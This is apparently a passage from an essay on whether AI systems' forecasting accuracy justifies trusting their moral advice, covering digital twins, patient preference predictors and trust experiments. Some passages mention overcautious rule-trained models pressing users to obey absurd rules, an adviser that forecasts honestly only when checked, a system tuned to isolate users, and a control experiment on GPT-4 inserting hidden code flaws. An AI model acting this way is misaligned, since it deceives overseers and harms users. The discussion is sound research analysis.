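The woman is asking about one man, and, as with the rent lottery, an average effect may not apply to him. Some researchers try to predict individuals by building digital twins, which are language models given a lot of information about one person. Peng, Gui and colleagues built such twins for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), using people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people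 and their twins.

The twins scored about 75% on a measure of how close their answers came to those of the people they modeled. Random answers scored 63%, and a model given only 14 demographic facts did as well as the full twin. Scores on this measure run high because most people give similar answers. If everyone answers 3, 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 4 scores at least 83% without distinguishing between people. When Peng and colleagues instead measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too, the average correlation was 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

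*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports much the same for personality questionnaires. Models with low average error were often predicting a typical person, though GPT-4 did somewhat better for certain traits.

Moral preferences may be no easier to predict. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney and asked them to predict the rest. The examples helped little or not at all. Yet a small neural network trained on the same 20 choices correctly predicted 82% of the person's other choices when the person had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also answer "undecided". So the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it.

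That suggests training models on human choices instead of describing people in a prompt. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur (*Nature*, 2025), a version of Meta's Llama model trained on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' own models did. It also did well when the experimenters changed the story or structure of a task.

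Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced a task's instructions with an order to choose one particular option, but Centaur often still gave answers that suited the original task. This doesn't matter for predicting more experiments of the same kind. But an adviser often has to predict reactions to a situation that nobody has studied, and a model that relies on patterns in old experiments could fail there without warning. The experiments Centaur was trained on were also mostly about things like gambling, learning and memory, so they provide little evidence about how a man feels when a friend refuses to help him.

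### What an incapacitated patient would want

Medicine has the longest history of trying to predict one person's wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Doctors revived her, but lack of oxygen had badly damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial nutrition. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed strongly about what she would have wanted.

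*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains and defends the substituted judgment standard, under which whoever decides for a patient should try to decide as the patient would have. For anyone who accepts this evaluative premise, the decisive empirical premise is what the patient would have chosen. It matters most when no option is medically best and the choice depends on how the patient would have weighed survival against disability.

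Nobody can ask S, so nobody can check a prediction about her directly. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, researchers use hypothetical cases instead:

1. They describe a situation, such as a stroke that leaves the patient in a coma and on a ventilator.
2. They ask a patient who can still decide which treatments she would want.
3. They ask her relative, separately, to predict her answers.
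4. They count how often the two agree.

One review combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that relatives rarely get more than 68% right. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% across studies relevant to dementia, with results from 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, relatives were considerably more accurate when they had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand.

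*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, however, maintains that relatives do no better than chance. Relatives could score 68% on yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss would get 50%, without knowing anything about their own patient. For example, if 70 out of 100 patients would want a ventilator and every relative says yes, the relatives will be right 70% of the time. Some researchers therefore also report kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often patients and relatives each say yes. In this example kappa is zero.

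In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to replace or supplement relatives' guesses about what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a process in which researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and a statistical model would use the answers to estimate the wishes of a patient with similar characteristics.

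*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first working version, tested on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and aging. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of information in medical records, and a third on richer information about each person's preferences. All three were more accurate than participants' own partners at predicting whether participants would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, but always guessing the more popular answer might score nearly as well, depending on how many participants wanted resuscitation. The comparison with partners is still useful, because partners are often the people who decide.

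A more ambitious proposal is to train a language model on what a patient wrote before losing capacity. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that producing text like the patient's is a different task from predicting her medical choices. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, a model could find the message. If she wrote mainly about work and holidays, the model might imitate her style perfectly and still have little basis for predicting whether she would accept the tube. The poor results for digital twins strengthen this objection.

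Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust, and medical records often leave out what marginalized patients want. A model trained on these records may learn which orders doctors wrote down rather than what patients wanted.

About 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict, so even a system that correctly predicted every patient's present yes-or-no answer would match only about 70% of their later answers. If a system correctly predicts 70% of present answers, and patients are equally likely to switch whether or not it was right about them, it will match about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of their later answers.

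This is a problem for any forecast of later endorsement. It also means someone has to decide whether a person's earlier wishes or present contentment should count for more, which no forecast can settle. For example, a man who always said he would refuse antibiotics if he developed dementia may now have dementia and enjoy his garden.

### Riaz's proposal to learn from advisees' lives

So far, people's reactions have served only to test predictions. In 2021 the philosopher Amber Riaz proposed that what happens to people after they take moral advice can show whether the advice was *right*, which would give morality the independent check that McGrath thinks it lacks. The proposal goes roughly like this:

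1. Someone starts to act on an adviser's moral advice.
2. Certain things in that person's life then get better or worse, while nothing else of significance changes.
3. Given common-sense background beliefs and some facts about the person's situation, an improvement suggests that the advice was correct.
4. The same thing happens in a high proportion of the cases in which the adviser gives advice.
5. The best explanation of so much correct advice is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

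Suppose a man has left his sister to care for their father alone, and an aunt tells him he ought to take over on weekends. Three months later, his sister is speaking to him again and he has stopped dreading family dinners. Neighbors who know the family can see the change. Riaz sets the examples in a close-knit, traditional community, where people know such things about each other.

The neighbors need some moral beliefs to see this as an improvement. Riaz accepts that, but replies that the reasoning involved is so elementary that the expert is still needed. That seems right about the aunt, since people can tell that a family's relationships have improved without knowing how to improve them.

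The proposal works less well for advice that is right but harms the person who follows it. An engineer who takes advice to report faked safety tests may lose her job and most of her friends, whereas advice to keep quiet would have received good feedback at once. Riaz grants that what is morally good and what is good for the person often differ, so the test can't just measure how much the advisee gained. Observers can also draw on their background belief that companies punish employees who report them, so they need not hold the lost job against the adviser. But that only stops the case from counting as a failure. To count it as a success, observers must consider the passengers who did not crash, or already believe that the engineer should have spoken up.

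People can also adapt to bad conditions. A wife whose husband belittles her may follow advice to be patient, find that the quarrels stop, and say that she is content. Riaz draws on the philosopher Peter Railton's observation that long-suffering groups often act on their discontent only when someone threatens or denies them a customary entitlement, and that genuine change can follow. Adaptation may therefore break down eventually and show that the advice was bad. But this could take decades, and some people never protest, so the advice would look successful in a record that ended after six months.

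Advice, like a performative forecast, can produce the reaction that seems to confirm it. If a system tells the woman that refusing her friend was brave, she may feel better however the refusal affected him. The condition that nothing else has changed rules out a pay rise or a new partner, but not encouragement given with the advice.

It also does not rule out that the problem would have improved anyway. People tend to ask for advice when things are at their worst. If 60% of family quarrels would cool within two months without advice, an adviser who recommends something harmless at random will seem to succeed 60% of the time. A counseling service could correct for this by giving some clients equally warm attention but no moral advice, then comparing how the two groups are doing later. It could also ask relatives who don't know what advice the client received how the client is doing.

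Even a record that survives all this might reflect knowledge of people more than knowledge of morality. The aunt may simply know her niece and nephew well. Riaz considers whether an adviser's non-moral knowledge could fully explain the success, and replies that practical advice must draw on at least some normative knowledge. But very little may be needed, and a user can supply it. If the man tells an AI system that he wants peace with his sister, the system only needs to predict what will bring peace.

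### Forecasting approval of a just reform

Peace and approval are also not always the right goals. In 1961 the Freedom Riders, a group of black and white activists, rode buses through the American South to challenge segregation at bus stations. When Gallup asked Americans who had heard of them, 61% disapproved of their actions. A forecast of exactly 61% would have done extremely well under any scoring rule, but it would not have been evidence that segregation should continue.

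The riders still had good reason to want forecasts of people's reactions. A mob in Alabama burned one of their buses, and better predictions might have helped them choose a route or arrange protection. They would also have wanted to know whether the disapproval would last, since most Americans now honor them. But if a system had advised them to stay home because most Americans would disapprove, it would also have relied on the evaluative premise that people should give up a just protest when the majority dislikes it. An accurate forecast would not have been a reason to accept that premise.

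## From accurate prediction to sound moral judgment

An AI system could have forecast every reaction to the Freedom Rides and still have given the riders bad advice. Even so, most people would hesitate to ignore an adviser who had been right for years about everything they could check. The argument for trusting such an adviser on moral questions goes roughly like this:

1. The system predicts well.
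2. Its track record covers the factual claims behind this recommendation.
3. Those claims are decisive, so the recommendation would change if they were false.
4. Skill at predicting goes with skill at weighing values.
5. So the system's moral verdict deserves more trust.

The conclusion can mean two things. In the modest version, the verdict is less likely to be wrong because of a factual mistake, and premises 1 to 3 are enough to support this. In the ambitious version, which requires premise 4, the system is also a better judge of what matters. This version would apply even to advice that depends on no prediction, such as whether to forgive a parent who has died.

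Premise 1 is true of the best AI systems on public questions that resolve within months. Premise 2 is false more often, because a good record on such questions may not extend to questions about the woman's friend. She can check premise 3 with the change-the-fact test.

### How far better facts improve a verdict

Suppose that premises 1 to 3 hold. Let *q* be the chance that the system has the decisive facts right, and *r* the chance that it weighs the values rightly. When it does both, assume that its verdict is correct. Otherwise the verdict may still be correct by luck, with a chance of *g*. Then:

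reliability = qr + (1 − qr)g

A verdict based on the wrong facts or weights can still be right by luck if another reason supports it, such as the woman needing the money for her own rent.

With *r* at 0.6 and *g* at 0.3, the results are:

| Chance that the facts are right | Facts and weighing both right | Correct by luck | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
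| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

Raising *q* from 0.6 to 0.95 reduces the number of wrong verdicts from 45 in 100 to 30, a worthwhile improvement. But even perfect facts would leave 28 wrong verdicts in 100, because the system would still weigh values badly in some cases. With *q* at 0.95, improving the weighing from 0.6 to 0.8 raises reliability to 0.83, a level that further fact-checking alone could not reach.

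A high *q* is also harder to reach than it looks, because *q* is the chance that *all* the decisive facts are right. If advice depends on five independent predictions and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

Multiplying *q* by *r* assumes that factual errors and weighing errors occur independently. They may not, since a system might adjust its forecasts to suit the verdict it favors. In the extreme case, with *q* and *r* both at 0.6, the system gets the facts wrong exactly when it weighs the values wrongly. Reliability is then 0.6, and correcting the facts would add nothing, because the weighing in those cases would still be wrong.

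Nobody can measure *r* for a real system, because there is no independent check on how well anyone weighs values. People also disagree about what weighing values "rightly" means. It could mean matching a moral truth, or matching what the user would endorse after careful thought. The formula works for either meaning, but its results are only as accurate as the guesses that go into it. It is useful mainly for showing that better facts can improve moral judgment only up to a limit.

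### What a good record says about values

The ambitious conclusion needs a different calculation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a system has sound moral judgment. She also thinks that a system with sound moral judgment has a 0.9 chance of a good forecasting record, and one without it has a 0.7 chance. If there were 1,000 such systems, they would divide up like this:

| | Good record | Poor record | Total |
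|---|---|---|---|
| Sound moral judgment | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No sound moral judgment | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 systems with good records, 270 have sound moral judgment, so learning that a system has a good record raises her belief from 0.3 to 0.36. Of the 240 with poor records, only 30 do, so learning of a poor record lowers it to 0.125. This is Bayes' theorem, which for a good record gives:

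0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

A poor record changes her belief much more than a good one does. A good record is common among systems both with and without sound judgment, so it does little to help her tell them apart. A poor record is three times as common among systems without sound judgment. Similarly, failing an eye test is a good reason not to let someone fly a plane, although passing one hardly shows that they can.

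All of this depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.7, which is premise 4 in numbers. If both figures were 0.7, her belief would stay at 0.3 whatever the record showed. That would be reasonable for someone who thinks moral judgment is only weighing, since a wise grandmother can be bad at predicting elections. If the figures were 0.9 and 0.3, a good record would raise her belief to 0.56.

The 0.9 and 0.7 describe a whole forecasting record, so she should multiply the odds by 9/7 only once, not for each successful forecast. Further successes only make it more certain that the system is a good forecaster. Once she is sure of that, her belief that it has good values should stay at 0.36, even after a thousand more successes. Multiplying by 9/7 for each of ten successes would wrongly raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.84.

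A good record will also become weaker evidence of sound judgment as good forecasting becomes more common. If 99% of systems with sound judgment and 97% of the others had good records, a good record would raise her belief only from 0.3 to 0.304. A poor record would still lower it to 0.125.

### Evidence for the link

Some evidence suggests that habits learned from forecasting carry over to other tasks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained language models on forecasting questions generated automatically from the news. The models' forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated, and their calibration also improved on other popular benchmarks. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training models to reason by rewarding only correct answers can harm their calibration on new tasks. When the researchers also rewarded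 honest statements of confidence, both accuracy and calibration improved on new tasks.

A moral adviser should know when it is unsure, but these studies show only that calibration carries over between subjects where someone can look up the answers.

*MoReBench* (2025) tested moral reasoning, which is closer to moral judgment than forecasting is. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria of good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (very harmful to include) to +3 (essential). An AI model then judged which criteria other models' reasoning met. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted its score on this test. That counts against a general link between intelligence and moral reasoning, although the study did not compare moral reasoning with forecasting.

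The benchmark may be too noisy to reveal a link. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. But more capable models did do better in a sample of 100 cases, where three leading models' answers scored between 68 and 72 and those of four small, older models scored between 53 and 59.

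*MoReBench* also doesn't measure whether a model's final weighing is correct. To check that the criteria were fair, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. Scoring opposite conclusions similarly is a strength in a test of reasoning, but it means a model could score well and still give the wrong verdict.

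Very capable models can still weigh moral considerations badly. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, but he reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that training models to follow rules has made them insist that *users* follow rules, even absurd or unjust ones. A model with this fault might predict perfectly what would happen if a nurse broke a pointless hospital rule to let a dying man see his dog, and still tell her not to.

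The link between accurate prediction and sound moral judgment is plausible for habits such as calibration, but there is little evidence that it extends to how much weight a system gives to freedom, loyalty or suffering. None of these studies compares forecasting scores with moral judgment. Such a study would need an agreed measure of sound moral judgment, and anyone who had that measure could use it to test the systems directly.

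### Shulman's proposal and the Carl plan

Carl Shulman has proposed a way to build the link deliberately. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested finding out which rules of reasoning work on questions with knowable answers, and then applying them to harder questions:

1. Write down rules of reasoning in ordinary language. One might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favored the other political side. Another is to state a hypothesis before looking at the data.
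2. Have AI systems answer questions with knowable answers while following these rules, and see which rules make them more accurate.
3. Choose a set of rules that is as small and simple as possible. In a huge rulebook, someone could hide the answer they wanted to every question.
4. Train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
5. Have systems that follow the rules work on philosophical and moral questions.

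Shulman's best example is the Registered Report, where a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. The researchers therefore gain nothing by searching their data for something striking. Shulman said that only about half the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, but that Registered Reports replicate about as well as they should. Someone who knows this has good reason to trust a Registered Report even if nobody ever repeats the study.

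The abolitionists reasoned similarly when they distrusted the moral judgment of people who profited from slavery. Shulman would apply this reasoning systematically and on a much larger scale.

He also suggested a test that lies between easy questions and moral ones. Researchers could give a system only the evidence available in 1900 and see whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. The test would show whether the system's rules work when the evidence is thin, provided it had never read anything written later.

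In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog restated the proposal as "the Carl plan". Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or approaches to reasoning. One might rely heavily on intuitions, while another might favor simple theories even when they fit the data less well. Developers would test the systems in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best one the questions whose answers nobody can check. They could also combine the answers of several top systems to reduce the influence of any one system's quirks.

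Shulman's version tests rules and keeps few of them, while the Carl plan selects whole systems. The Carl plan is therefore more exposed to a problem familiar from hiring, where a successful candidate brings along traits the interview never tested. If two systems reason identically about everything observable, but one gives intuitions about particular cases priority over moral principles and the other does the reverse, their forecasts will match exactly. Forecasting scores can eliminate careless systems, but they can't help anyone choose between these two.

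### Starting intuitions

Bentham's Bulldog raises another worry, that reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent, so a system that starts with mistaken moral intuitions could end up consistent and wrong. For example, one system might start from the view that people have a right to make their own mistakes, and another from the view that only well-being matters. Both could reason without error from the same facts about the woman's friend and still disagree about whether to pressure him into treatment.

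Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might also give it accurate intuitions. Many human intuitions go wrong because of biases, such as caring little more about a million deaths than about a thousand because we can't picture either. A superintelligence would presumably not have such biases. That is a fair point about how we respond to large numbers, but someone free of every known bias still has to decide how much freedom matters compared with health.

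A broader reply is that people know many things they can't verify. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that stars still exist after they have moved beyond the visible universe, even though evolution selected our ancestors for having children, not for philosophy. A reader commenting on the website of Forethought, which published the essay, objected that our confidence about those stars comes from physics, which observations support in many other ways. This seems right to me. To have the same kind of confidence in a moral claim, we would need a moral theory that had also passed many tests, and McGrath complained that such tests are missing.

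Another reader argued that if checkable and uncheckable subjects differ, we should try to adjust for the differences instead of simply extrapolating. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also test systems on uncheckable questions whose answers we are confident about. The reader wanted to go further and ask whether the systems' rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves.

Testing systems on moral questions we are confident about would help. If a system judged it acceptable to torture children for fun, nobody should trust its advice about care homes, however accurately it predicted falls. But this test relies on our own moral judgment, so it is no longer an independent check. It also works best where we least need advice, since most people are confident about torture but unsure how to weigh an addict's freedom against his health.

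### A method that may be particular to humans

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, raises a deeper objection in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He describes much of philosophy as working out how to apply our concepts to unfamiliar cases. People compare general principles with their intuitions about particular cases, then revise one or the other until they fit together. For example, they might start by thinking that cruelty to dogs is wrong, then ask what that implies about using pigs in medical experiments.

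Carlsmith suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to the pigs. We may simply care about extending them in *our* way, which could depend on quirks of human psychology. If so, teaching an AI system ethics would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. A system can succeed at physics and forecasting by using methods that any intelligent species would probably discover, so its success would be little evidence that it had learned the human way of doing ethics.

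He adds that other hard subjects provide some feedback. We can't yet grade a forecast for 2040, but we can grade the same forecaster's predictions for next year. In ethics, we can see how opinions change and where they converge, but that doesn't show whether the opinion people converge on is right.

Carlsmith thinks some skills and habits may carry over to philosophy from subjects with clearer answers. He lists the calibration and humility of good forecasters among the skills that might help, and he suggests that a preference for simple explanations may have come into philosophy from those subjects.

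Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. If moral truth depends on what we would value under ideal conditions, it is a fact about people, and AI systems might be good at predicting it. Researchers could test a modest version of this by asking a system to predict how two weeks of reading and discussion would change 200 people's views on using pigs in medical experiments, and then running the study.

That would be a useful test, but two weeks is far from ideal conditions. Someone would also have to choose the books and decide whose reflection counts, and those are partly moral choices. If people reached different views, even a perfect forecast of every view would not show which one the system should use when it gives advice.

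### A skilled predictor with bad aims

A con artist needs to predict people well, and an AI system might likewise understand the woman and her friend perfectly and use that understanding against them. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of human-like philosophy by default, but thinks the larger problem is making them disposed to do it. Lazar similarly distinguishes understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and notes that either can exist without the other. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found a mild version of this gap in some models, which gave morally mature justifications for less mature choices.

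Better facts can make advice worse when the system giving it has bad aims. Suppose a company has trained a system to keep people talking to it, so that it usually gives too little weight to their friendships and weighs values correctly in only 20% of cases. When it has the facts wrong, its advice is correct 40% of the time by accident. When it has the facts right but weighs them badly, its advice is correct only 10% of the time, because accurate facts help it keep people away from their friends. Raising the chance that its facts are right from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers its reliability from 0.33 to 0.29.

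The simple formula left this out because it used the same value of *g* whether or not the facts were right. The modest conclusion therefore also requires that the system is at least trying to give good advice. A forecasting record cannot establish that, since a dishonest adviser could make honest forecasts whenever someone was checking them.

Researchers have some ways to look for bad aims directly. Carlsmith recommends studying how systems behave in new situations and developing tools that show how they reach their answers. Shulman's fourth step, training a system to deceive people within the rules, would show what the rules fail to catch. He cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which researchers tried to stop GPT-4 from inserting hidden security flaws into computer code. They made progress but didn't stop every attempt.

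Shulman also suggests that political rivals could each train their own system for predictive accuracy. If the rival systems gave the same answer to a factual question, there would be less reason to suspect that either side had distorted the facts. This would help protect users from a company that wanted to mislead them about evictions or clinics, though the rivals would still have to decide for themselves how much a friendship is worth.

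### How people extend trust

People who consult AI systems will not usually work through any of this. Experiments suggest that they extend trust from one subject to another too easily, and often in the opposite direction, trusting a source's factual skill because it shares their values.

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to sort colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". The categories were random, so nobody could learn them. Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political claims, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. They also saw answers from four sources, which they thought were earlier participants but were algorithms. Two sources classified 80% of the shapes correctly and two classified 50% correctly. In each pair, one source agreed with the participant on 80% of the political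 claims and the other on 20%.

Participants then sorted 120 more shapes, each time choosing which of two sources to hear from. The researchers had told them they could earn a bonus for doing well. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. The table shows how often they chose each source and how they rated its skill with shapes, from 0 to 100.

| Source | Share of choices, experiment 1 | Share of choices, experiment 2 | Rated skill, experiment 1 | Rated skill, experiment 2 |
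|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Not like-minded, 80% accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Not like-minded, 50% accurate | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, participants thought a source who shared their politics but guessed at random was better at the shape task than an accurate source who disagreed with them politically. In experiment 1 (97 participants), they also chose to hear from the like-minded guesser more often. In experiment 2 (101 participants), that preference was not statistically significant, though participants still favored like-minded sources overall. This stage included only people who had correctly learned which sources shared their politics, so the effect may be weaker among people who pay less attention.

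Marks and colleagues also checked whether accuracy with shapes made a source seem more like-minded, which is closer to the ambitious argument. Overall, it did not. Participants rated the accurate like-minded source slightly more similar to themselves than the less accurate one (81 versus 77 in experiment 1), but accuracy did not make the other two sources seem more similar.

Credentials do not solve the problem. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, asked 1,776 people about a researcher who had written a book on abortion. The researcher's opinion on abortion affected trust more than twice as much as qualifications did. Participants put more trust in a mechanical engineer with little research experience who agreed with them than in a medically trained researcher with long experience who did not. So users may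 overrate the forecasts of an AI system whose moral views they like and ignore very good forecasts from one whose views they dislike.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on moral advice itself, with participants in Britain. The dilemmas were everyday ones, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which recommended either the selfish or the altruistic option. Participants marked on a 100-point scale what the person facing the dilemma should do.

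The first experiment, with 189 people, attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced them about as much when it was attributed to ChatGPT. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice.

In the second experiment, 490 participants could judge an AI system by its earlier advice. They first answered a dilemma, then had three exchanges with the system, called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants then saw AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma, which was the same in both versions,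 and answered again.

Participants rated the useless version as much less trustworthy, but its moral advice influenced them just as much. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart after the helpful exchanges and about 29 points apart after the useless ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes it unlikely that a good record added more than about 5 points to the advice's influence.

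The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for the selfish option. A bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons were no more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated, moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this last result and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people tend to follow advice unless something in it looks obviously wrong.

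A table of scored forecasts is much more informative than a record of three conversations, and might have more influence. But a company that publishes such a table should not rely on users' ratings to find out whether the table works, because in the second experiment participants' ratings of AdviceAI tracked its record well, while the influence of its moral advice did not.
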